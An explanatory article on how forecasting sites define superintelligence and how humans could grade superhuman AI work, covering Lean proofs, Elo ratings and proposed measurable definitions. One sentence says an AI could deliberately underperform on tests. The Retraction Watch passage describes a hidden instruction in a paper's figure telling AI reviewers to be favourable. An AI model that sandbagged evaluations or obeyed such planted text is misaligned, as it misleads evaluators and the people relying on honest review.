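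The questions also attract different groups of forecasters. About 1,800 people have forecast a date for weak AGI and 1,900 for general AI, but only 357 have forecast the gap to superintelligence. If people who expect a fast takeoff are more interested in that question, its median will be shorter than the larger group's would have been. The LessWrong post offers a similar theory, that the pool of forecasters is too small.

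Even on the generous estimate, though, the October 2025 forecasts put superintelligence at about the same time as an AI that can assemble a model car and pass an exam. To believe both forecasts, a forecaster has to think that almost nothing separates those tests from matching the best surgeons, therapists and athletes. It seems more likely that some people answer the question's title and not its definition. The LessWrong post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports that the superintelligence question uses the same definition of strong AI as the question about general AI, but the superintelligence question's definition is far more demanding. If someone checking for this problem could confuse the two definitions, casual forecasters probably do too.

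Another commenter on the forum was harsher, arguing that the numbers are noise because nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods. Someone replied that Metaculus is still better than a newspaper column for a person who knows little about the subject. There is no track record to settle this, so one of the few available tests is to check whether related forecasts are compatible. It is a weak test because consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

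### When does the clock start?

The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on when AGI arrives, and people already disagree about whether it has. In his notes, the researcher Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it almost always matches or beats a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. He adds that Metaculus has stricter criteria. Two people who agree completely about superintelligence could therefore measure different gaps. If superintelligence arrives in January 2030, the gap is 82 months counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, but 28 months counting from September 2027, the latest median for weak AGI.

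The superintelligence question takes its starting point from Metaculus' weak AGI question, which uses four tests. An AI can fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with ability. One test forbids training on ten or more SAT exams. In the discussion of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader suspected that every current language model has SAT questions in its training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator chose to rely on expert consensus instead, which another trader complained was very vague. Similarly, a judge in the Turing test can identify a chatbot by asking for something its developer has told it to refuse.

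Under a strict reading of the SAT rule, an AI trained on hundreds of SAT exams could outperform every mathematician alive and still not qualify as weakly general. A superintelligence could then arrive with no weak AGI before it, and the superintelligence question would have no answer because it would have no starting date. Metaculus can avoid this by accepting a developer's statement or asking its panel to decide, but the starting date then depends on someone's judgement instead of the tests.

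The term "AGI" becomes less useful as AI approaches the threshold. A comment on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the space above it. From a distance, both ideas are useful and it's obvious which is higher, but someone entering the cloud can't say exactly where it begins. This imprecision matters little for a forecast made decades ahead. But the gap between AGI and superintelligence has a median forecast of 28 months, so a two-year disagreement about when AGI began would be nearly as large as the gap itself.

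### A bet on the superintelligence question

The wording of a question matters more when people bet on it. Vasco Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, offered to bet $10,000 in January 2025 dollars against people who expect superintelligence soon. He would pay if the Metaculus question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and they would pay him if it hadn't. Ignoring doubts about payment, this is a fair bet for someone whose median date for superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, is the end of 2028. Metaculus forecasters had no reason to accept, because in late 2024 their medians for weak AGI and for the gap from there to superintelligence added up to about March 2031, and the long tails would push the date later still.

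Grilo had made similar offers to some prominent people who worry about AI, without success. He thinks the most likely reason is that people don't really believe in short timelines. Other commenters doubted that the winner could collect after superintelligence arrived, but two objections were about the wording of the question.

The critic who quoted the "consensus" rule argued that a bet on this question has little to do with the subject of Grilo's post, a survey of when AI will be able to automate every task and occupation. Media and historical consensus could settle the question before AI had automated any occupation. Grilo replied by quoting the definition, which he thought pointed strongly towards full automation. I think both are partly right, because the consensus rule describes how people will find out whether the definition has been met. A careful resolver would look for a consensus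 that an AI meets the definition, but one may never form, since nobody outside Metaculus has a reason to debate casens' seven-day rule. The resolver would then have to rely on whatever newspapers mean by "superintelligence", and Grilo could lose the bet even if the AI still couldn't do some ordinary tasks, such as cooking.

Another commenter worried that the starting point, weak AGI, might be too ambiguous to date. The question might then never resolve unambiguously, even after superintelligence exists, which could discourage people who expect superintelligence soon. Grilo replied that his bet depends only on the date of superintelligence, and that an ambiguous resolution would be neutral because neither side would pay. The bet would be neutral if Metaculus declared the question ambiguous, but not if the question stayed open while people argued about weak AGI. Under his terms, he wins if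 the question hasn't resolved by the end of 2028, so he could collect $10,000 even if superintelligence already exists.

### Manifold's markets

Metaculus tries to define superintelligence, then relies on consensus to determine when it arrived. On Manifold, where anyone can create a market and choose how to settle it, some creators rely on consensus without defining superintelligence.

On one Manifold market, people bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between the site's users deciding that AGI exists and deciding that superintelligence does. Its creator objects to criteria chosen by a single person and uses two monthly polls instead. One is about weak AGI and the other, planned to begin in September 2024, is about weak superintelligence. Neither poll defines its term, except that the system needn't be able to manipulate the physical world. The period runs from the first month when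 more people vote yes than no on AGI to the first month when the same happens for superintelligence.

Resolving the market by polls solves some of Metaculus' problems, because polls always give a dated result and nobody has to interpret any criteria. But polls measure opinion, which can change at a different speed from the technology. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. If voters slowly get used to calling chatbots AGI and reach a majority only in 2029, just as a startling new system persuades them that superintelligence exists, the market will record a fast takeoff however long the real one took. Traders can also vote in the polls that decide their bets. The creator even had to plan for a majority accepting superintelligence before AGI, an order that no sensible pair of definitions allows.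 In that case, the market would resolve to yes.

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* relies on "general consensus among experts" to decide when AGI has arrived. A fast takeoff requires that, within six months of the first AGI, ASI arrive and cause major social, political or environmental change. The market gives no test for ASI, so a resolver has to infer it from the change. But one or two of the listed examples are enough, and they include mass layoffs and a solution to a long-standing problem in mathematics or physics. An AI far below superintelligence could produce either. One clause requires ASI to be directly responsible for the change, while another accepts change attributable to an AGI, so a resolver who saw the layoffs still wouldn't know which kind of AI had caused them.

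In February 2026 the prices were 20% for a fast takeoff before 2030 and 84% for after 2030 or never. These add up to 104%, a sign that the market had little money in it.

A third approach is to let the market's creator judge the outcome. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is about whether one AI will stay unrivalled for long enough to become more powerful than any single government. The creator will resolve it with clarifications from Jacy Anthis, whose prediction it repeats, and has invited traders to help define "superintelligence" more rigorously. The market was trading at 64% before people had agreed on a definition.

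## Can humans grade work that is better than any human's?

Even if forecasters agreed on a definition of superintelligence, someone would still have to find out whether a system met it. A common reason for leaving the threshold vague is the worry that nobody could, because the examiners would be less capable than the system. Three problems lie behind this worry. No system can score above 100% on a test with an answer key. Timing people to get a human baseline becomes very expensive for long tasks. And graders who can't follow a piece of work may reject it when it is good or accept it when it is bad. Only the last problem comes from the limits of human understanding, and many fields avoid it.

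### Tests with an answer key

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers. Problems in the hardest level, Tier 4, can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5 Pro led an early round with 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That score, equal to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because it is on a corrected set of problems.

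Suppose another system could solve all 41 problems in a minute, as well as problems that no living mathematician could solve. It would score only one point higher than Astra. FrontierMath covers most branches of mathematics, so probably no single person could get full marks, and a perfect score may already be well above what any individual could achieve. But the score can't show how far a system surpasses people, because the people who wrote the test had to be able to answer it.

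Answer keys also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, 42% of the original set in total. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A system that answers correctly where the key is wrong loses the point. This matters most near the top of the scale, where one error in the key can lower a score from 41 to 40.

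Testers can learn a little more from a saturated test by measuring how quickly or cheaply a system finishes it. But a system that gives an expert's answers a thousand times faster than the expert isn't giving better answers. Any score may also be too low, because a system could deliberately underperform.

### The price of a human baseline

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR therefore needs people to attempt the tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updated in May 2026, METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest systems had reached 16 hours by then.

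Kokotajlo had raised this worry a few months earlier, in an AI Futures Project post of December 2025. He pointed out that tasks and human baselines get exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer, and feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. People might then be unable to tell whether time horizons were growing steadily or starting to grow much faster, which he called scary.

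Human baselines quickly become more expensive as time horizons lengthen. Kokotajlo puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon becomes 128 hours after one year, or about three working weeks, and 1,024 hours after two years, or about six working months. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 20 frontier tasks, the baselines would take 960 hours of work today and about 61,000 hours two years from now. That is roughly 30 years of full-time work. At $200,000 a year, it would cost about $6 million, which a large AI company could easily pay.

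Extra money can't easily shorten the time a human baseline takes. A six-month task takes a person six months, and in that time the AI time horizon would nearly triple, so the baseline would be out of date when it arrived. As Kokotajlo understands it, METR's longer tasks also tended to have more skilled people working on them, so the human standard wasn't the same along the whole scale.

Even with unlimited money, a time horizon is a poor measure of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and the horizon would then be infinite for both a system slightly better than people and one vastly better. Kokotajlo would rather track how much AI speeds up human programmers, but that measure also stops meaning much once the programmers have nothing left to contribute.

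### When the grader can't follow the work

Some recent mathematics by AI is already too hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's claimed solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". If the proof is correct, he would have rejected a real solution.

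Readers can also overrate work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the proofs. The error was presenting known results as new, not misjudging difficult mathematics. Nobody can certify work as better than any human's without checking what people have already done.

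Using another AI as the grader only helps if people have reason to trust it. Information Age reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results from an unreleased OpenAI model, called it "a serious hallucination". Someone who couldn't read the proof couldn't tell which model was wrong. AI graders can also be manipulated. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a journal article with a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to be favourable, written inside a figure in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

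A grader doesn't have to be as good as the person being graded. A student can follow a proof she would never have found, and a football referee can judge players who are better at football than he is. Whether a grader can judge work better than their own depends on what the verdict is based on, which differs between tasks.

| What settles the verdict | Examples | Does the grader have to follow the work? | Can graders measure the size of the lead over people? |
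|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | Games, machine-checked proofs, code with a set of tests | No | In games, yes. A proof or a test is only passed or failed |
| A later outcome | Predictions, experiments, engineering | No, but someone has to wait | Often, if there are enough cases |
| Opinion | Strategy, philosophy, much of research | Yes | Only as far as the graders can see |

One piece of work can fall into more than one row. For example, a computer can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians have to judge whether it is important.

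### Measuring a lead in games

Chess has had a way to measure distance above the best human for decades, and it requires no understanding of the moves. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

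E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If a human champion is rated 2,850 and a program 3,250, the program is 400 points ahead. The exponent is then −1 and the program's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so it should score about 91 points in a 100-game match. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets how quickly ratings move. With K at 10, the program gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss, so its rating holds steady if it wins ten games for each one it loses.

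Matches against people stop being informative when the gap gets large. A program 800 points ahead should score 0.990 per game and one 1,200 points ahead 0.999, so over 100 games their expected scores differ by less than one point. Testers therefore let programs play each other. If program A beats the champion by ten to one, and program B beats A by ten to one, the formula puts B 800 points above the champion, at odds of 100 to 1, even if B has never played a human. Testers can keep extending this chain to stronger programs, whereas an answer key is limited to what its authors know.

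The method assumes that strength lies on a single scale. If B has only learned to exploit a weakness peculiar to A, B's rating will be too high. The usual remedy is to have B play many different opponents. Ratings also bunch together near perfect play, because two nearly perfect players draw almost every game, but this limit comes from the game rather than the rating method.

Elo ratings work in chess because the rules decide who won. Some websites rank chatbots with much the same mathematics, but they ask visitors which of two answers they prefer. A chatbot's rating therefore wouldn't rise if its answers improved in ways that visitors couldn't see.

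### Proofs that no human has read

Reviewing a proof by hand is slow even for people who know the answer. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems set by leading specialists. OpenAI ran a model on all ten and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of that burden. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and one person reading a line a minute would need about 140 working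 years to finish it. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was identical to the vetted statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the circularity is less worrying than it sounds,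 because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to turn up in another, and because a proof checker follows fixed rules instead of making statistical guesses as Claude does.

Human judgement was still needed, but only to check the statement, which is short. If the statement did not express the intended claim, Lean would still certify a valid proof of it.

A related gap appears in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published it in September as both a paper and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who studies the paper is reading an argument that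 the computer never checked.

Writing proofs in Lean can also be harder than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. Epoch's benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean for $300 or less. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Because the budgets also had to cover writing the Lean version, the scores may understate how much mathematics the models could find.

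This test has no human ceiling because nobody knew the answers, so the number of previously unsolved problems a system solves is a candidate criterion for superintelligence. But solving one doesn't show that people couldn't have, since mathematicians might have solved the same problem with more time, money or interest in it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. Unlike those benchmarks, the new problems had no answer keys.

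For OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The checking was less thorough for the 722 manuscripts. An OpenAI representative said that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

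OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit, and readers had not gone through all the manuscripts, so the number of withdrawals is very weak evidence of how many errors remain.

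Seven weeks later, some of the results were still unchecked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of them to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern was with the majority that had no Lean proof, according to Infobae. The unchecked results included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said this result had made his own work simpler, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a report in the Financial Times.

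One could reasonably accept the Lean-checked results now, if someone has confirmed that each formal statement means what the paper claims. The others have to wait for people to check them, and the backlog is growing. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

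Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Readers need the number of attempts to judge the model's capability from its hundreds of successes. If all 372 problems were among the 4,000, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the 4,000. But OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to release, so 9% is only a guess at the model's real success rate.

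### Waiting for the outcome

People can judge a weather forecast or a new alloy by seeing how it turns out, even though no rule can settle whether it is good. They don't need to know how the system arrived at its answer. Engineering is often the easiest case because the results are numerical. If an AI designs a battery that stores twice as much energy as the best human design of the same weight, anyone with the right instruments can measure the size of its lead.

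Predictions are noisier to grade. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a series of unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. A system that forecasts 80% every time will average 0.16, and a human expert who forecasts 70% will average 0.17. Nobody, however intelligent, can consistently beat 0.16, because the outcomes are partly chance. The lead of 0.01 is also small enough that a tester would need about 250 events before it was twice its standard error, the typical error due to luck.

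Collecting 250 events is easy if they are next month's weather in 250 cities, but it isn't realistic for wars. One-off decisions are also hard to grade. If a finance minister follows an AI's plan and the economy grows, nobody can observe what would have happened under the best human plan. Doctors and teachers get around this by trying different methods on many patients or pupils, but a minister can't try several plans on the same economy at once.

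*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test a model before the correct answers are known. Testers ask the model several related questions whose answers must fit together whatever the truth is. Formally, if the inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a known relation P, then the model's outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … must stand in a relation Q. For instance, swapping the colours in a chess position and turning the board around doesn't change how good it is for the player to move, so a program should give both versions the same evaluation. Similarly, the probability that somebody breaks a record by 2035 can't be lower than the probability that somebody breaks it by 2030.

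Researchers found violations of consistency rules in each of the settings they tested, including chess, where programs are far better than people. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if no human could say which one. Some models give varying answers to the same question, and averaging several answers can make them more consistent.

Passing the checks proves much less. A forecaster who knows nothing can answer 50% to every yes-or-no question and never contradict itself about an event and its opposite. As the chess results show, failing the checks doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, since people also contradict themselves. Consistency checks are good for finding mistakes in a system that nobody can otherwise grade, but they can't measure how far ahead of people it is.

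### Where the difficulty is real

People routinely grade superhuman work in games, formal proofs and well-specified engineering. They can also do it in forecasting and experimental science, but only after a delay and with a lot of data. The delay is a practical obstacle, though a resolver who needs an answer by a fixed date might find it as awkward as not knowing.

Grading superhuman work is difficult where opinion is the only test. Philosophy has no experiments to run, so if a system produced an argument too subtle for any living philosopher, we could not tell their rejection of it from their rejection of a bad one. Long-range strategy has the same problem when a decision is too unusual to repeat. Much of research also depends on opinion, even in mathematics. Bloom chose the 68 problems in Epoch's benchmark by his own sense of which were significant, and Epoch calls the method highly subjective.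 Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that mathematics has always been more about building structures and understanding them than about proving results. If she is right, a Lean certificate covers only part of what makes a mathematician good.

Testers can make some of these tasks easier to grade. They could judge a strategist by war games instead of essays, and a therapist by how patients are doing a year later. These measures usually miss something, because a war game is only as good as its rules and recovery isn't the only goal of therapy. Expert panels are the other option, but they are limited by what the experts can judge. Bostrom's "virtually all" fields would include many that are hard to test by results. A forecaster who leaves those fields out gets a threshold that people can check, but for something narrower than superintelligence as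 Bostrom defined it.

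## What measurable definitions have researchers proposed?

People can check superhuman work in many fields, so a precise definition of superintelligence should be possible. Researchers have attempted several, and four of these replace at least some of Bostrom's vague phrases with numbers. A forecasting site still couldn't use any of the four to settle a question, because each relies on a list of tasks that nobody has written or on human performances that nobody can observe.

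### Beating every human

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, inspired by the levels the car industry uses for self-driving. The scale rates a system on its performance (how it compares with people at a task) and its generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard). Level 0 is for systems without AI.

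| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans |

"Levels of AGI" defines ASI as a system that reaches level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that reaches level 5 on a single task is only "Superhuman Narrow AI", such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

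Two parts of this definition would help someone judge whether a forecast came true. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. A system also qualifies by its test performance, so the judge doesn't have to wait for companies to buy it.

Percentiles stop at 100, so a system that narrowly beats the best human gets the same rating as one that beats everyone by a huge margin. Morris and colleagues have no equivalent of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", which makes their ASI easier to reach than his superintelligence.

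Showing that a system beats everybody is also hard. If a system outperforms every skilled adult in a random sample, testers can be about 95% sure that the share of such adults who would beat it is below 3 divided by the number tested. Testing 300 people can rule out a share above 1%, which is enough for level 4, but ruling out a share above one in a million would take 3 million people. Testers can avoid this in fields with known champions, such as chess, because a system that beats the champion can probably beat everyone else, but many skills, such as negotiation, have no known champion.

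Comparing a system with a known champion doesn't always make its level clear. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at level 4, though they say their placements are approximate. An observer who took the match as proof could have put it at level 5.

The scale is even vaguer about breadth. Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but they also expect the share of a benchmark it must pass to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that outperformed everyone at 70% of tasks would be ASI by the "most" standard but probably not by the higher one. Morris and colleagues deliberately left the tasks and the share open so that people from many disciplines and organisations could help choose them.

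They also want testers to keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. This makes it harder for a developer to train a system to pass the test. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how an adjudicator could judge claims about AGI, points out that people can enlarge or narrow the task set after the fact, and that the party claiming success chooses it. A growing list is a particular problem for forecasters, because the target could change after they make their forecasts.

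Another open choice is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver who has modern safety technology. At level 5 this choice could decide the result, because people allowed to consult the system being tested could copy its answers and tie with it. The system could then never outperform 100% of them.

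### The 2026 work on uneven abilities

In January 2026 some of the same researchers published a follow-up about "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, score a model on each task by its distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

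Here *x* is the model's result, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results vary. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, while the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Its z-score was (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, which puts it in about the top 3% of the people it was compared with.

Unlike a percentile, a z-score can show how far ahead of humans a system is. The researchers suggest capping it, for example at 3, so that one extreme result doesn't distort the whole profile. They accept that the cap is somewhat arbitrary, and it suits their purpose of describing how uneven a model is. But a score capped at 3 hides any lead beyond that level, which about one person in 740 exceeds if human results follow a bell curve.

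The tests also limit how far above the human average a score can be. A perfect AIME score of 15 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, a perfect score is 1.57 standard deviations above the human average.

In the same paper, Morris and colleagues treat a system's AGI level as the "floor" beneath its abilities. If the floor means the system's weakest task, this is far stricter than the original scale. A system might outperform everyone at 99 tasks out of 100 and do the last one no better than an unskilled person. It would be ASI if it only had to reach level 5 on most tasks, but level 1 if its weakest task set the level.

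*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey from September, still gives the threshold for the top level as outperforming 100% of humans. It also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. With their categories, two observers who disagreed about whether a system was general enough to be ASI could still agree on how general it was.

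### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project has put a number on "greatly". Its model includes three milestones for very capable AI:

- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** its lead over the best human researcher at a leading AI company is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** the project's version of AGI, which at least matches top human experts.
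- **ASI:** its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project also replaces "virtually all cognitive tasks" with a condition about jobs. To count as TED-AI, a system dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough computers, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. ASI has to automate the same share of jobs at the higher standard.

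An observer could come fairly close to testing the TED-AI condition. Employers could try the system in a random sample of remote jobs, and with 400 jobs a result of 95% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The 5% allowance means that a few unusual jobs can't keep a system from qualifying. The three months also set how much preparation counts as part of the system's ability, though they are much more generous than the seven days with ordinary resources in Metaculus' superintelligence question. The trial would be expensive, and hundreds of employers and the system's developer would have to cooperate. Testing ASI also requires measuring the gap, and that part of the definition isn't observable.

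To measure the gap, the project expresses each ability as a number of standard deviations from the human median. It first works out what percentage of the relevant population the system outperforms. It then finds the point on a bell curve that has the same percentage below it. The median person is at 0, and someone who outperforms 99.9% of people is at 3.09. With *s* for these scores, the condition is

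s(ASI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

Since s(median) is 0, this simplifies to s(ASI) = 3 × s(best), so the AI has to be three times as far from the median as the best human is. The table shows how rare a person with that ability would be, depending on how exceptional the best human is.

| The best human is one in | Best human's score | ASI's score | A person this able would be about one in |
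|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.05 | 6.16 | 3 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.27 | 10^20 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 12.8 | 10^37 |

Only the first row needs a population no larger than the one alive today, and it would apply only if the best human were the best of about 50. The second row would need about a billion times as many people as have ever lived (about 100 billion) for one person to reach the ASI level by chance. The project therefore describes its method as drawing an unlimited number of people, for instance from parallel Earths.

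People's results often follow a bell curve near the middle, but no survey of human performance can check whether the curve holds at 9 standard deviations, so the method has to assume it does. A small error in the curve's shape there changes the estimated rarity of an ability by many powers of ten.

### Why the comparison population has to stay fixed

The answer also depends on who counts as the median professional. Suppose the best people in two professions are equally brilliant. One profession admits only a few hundred highly selected specialists, so its median member is close to the best, and the AI needs only a small lead over the best to reach twice that gap. The other admits almost anyone, so its median member is far below the best and the AI needs a much larger lead. The same AI could then be superintelligent in the first profession but not in the second, only because the professions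 recruit differently.

The project avoids this by using the same population for every job. Its median professional is the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. This makes the professions comparable, but it introduces another quantity that nobody can observe. Most SAT takers never train as patent lawyers, for example, so an observer would have to guess how good the median one would be if they all did.

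Some tasks also leave too little room above the best human. In chess, suppose the trained population has a median rating of 1,850, the champion is rated 2,850, and ability rises in step with ratings. ASI would then need a rating of 4,850, and the champion would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against it. The strongest programs are rated around 3,600, far short of that even though no human can beat them. A rating of 4,850 may be impossible, since ratings bunch together near perfect play.

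Bookkeeping has a similar problem. If the best bookkeeper makes almost no mistakes, a machine that makes none can't be much better. A resolver could count the machine's greater speed, but the project requires the system to be "qualitatively" that far above the best human, which suggests that speed wouldn't count. If more than 5% of remote jobs have a ceiling like this, no system could meet the definition.

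The project calculates the general milestones from AI's ability at AI research, a conversion it describes as very rough, and doesn't claim to observe any of these gaps. The definition gives its simulations a precise end point, which lets Lifland estimate the chance of reaching ASI within three years of automated coding. But an observer of real systems could not tell when they had reached that point.

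### A lead that passes if the test is long enough

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines superintelligence by a statistical test. Its autonomous AI (AAI) scale, named after one that ranks civilisations by the energy they use, runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-5 (superintelligence), with full AGI at AAI-4.

A system and a vetted set of expert teams do the same battery of tasks under the same constraints, including price caps. Testers group the tasks into families, with at least five in each, and score every result from 0 to 1. For each family, the system's margin is

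m = (q_A − q_H) / (sd / √n)

Here q_A is the system's average score, q_H is the experts' average, *sd* is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman if *m* is at least a threshold that the testers publish in advance, and Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families that count:

Γ = (families with m ≥ 2) / (all families)

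AAI-5 requires a coverage of at least 0.95. Anyone with the scores could do this arithmetic, so this is the most directly usable formula in the four proposals. However, *m* measures how sure the testers can be that the system is ahead, and gives little information about the size of its lead. The next table shows the same lead of 0.01 with an *sd* of 0.2.

| Tasks in the family | Margin *m* | Superhuman? |
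|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | No |
| 400 | 1 | No |
| 1,600 | 2 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5 | Yes |

A tester can therefore turn a one-point lead on a 100-point scale into a superhuman margin by adding tasks. But a system with a ten-point lead would fail in a family of only five tasks, because its margin would be about 1.1. To capture "greatly exceeds", the rule would also need to set a minimum lead.

Even a large true lead might not appear in the scores, because they can't go above 1. If the experts get 99 of 100 tasks completely right and one completely wrong, and the system gets all 100 right, the lead is 0.01 and the *sd* is about 0.1. With a margin of 1, the system would fail despite its perfect score.

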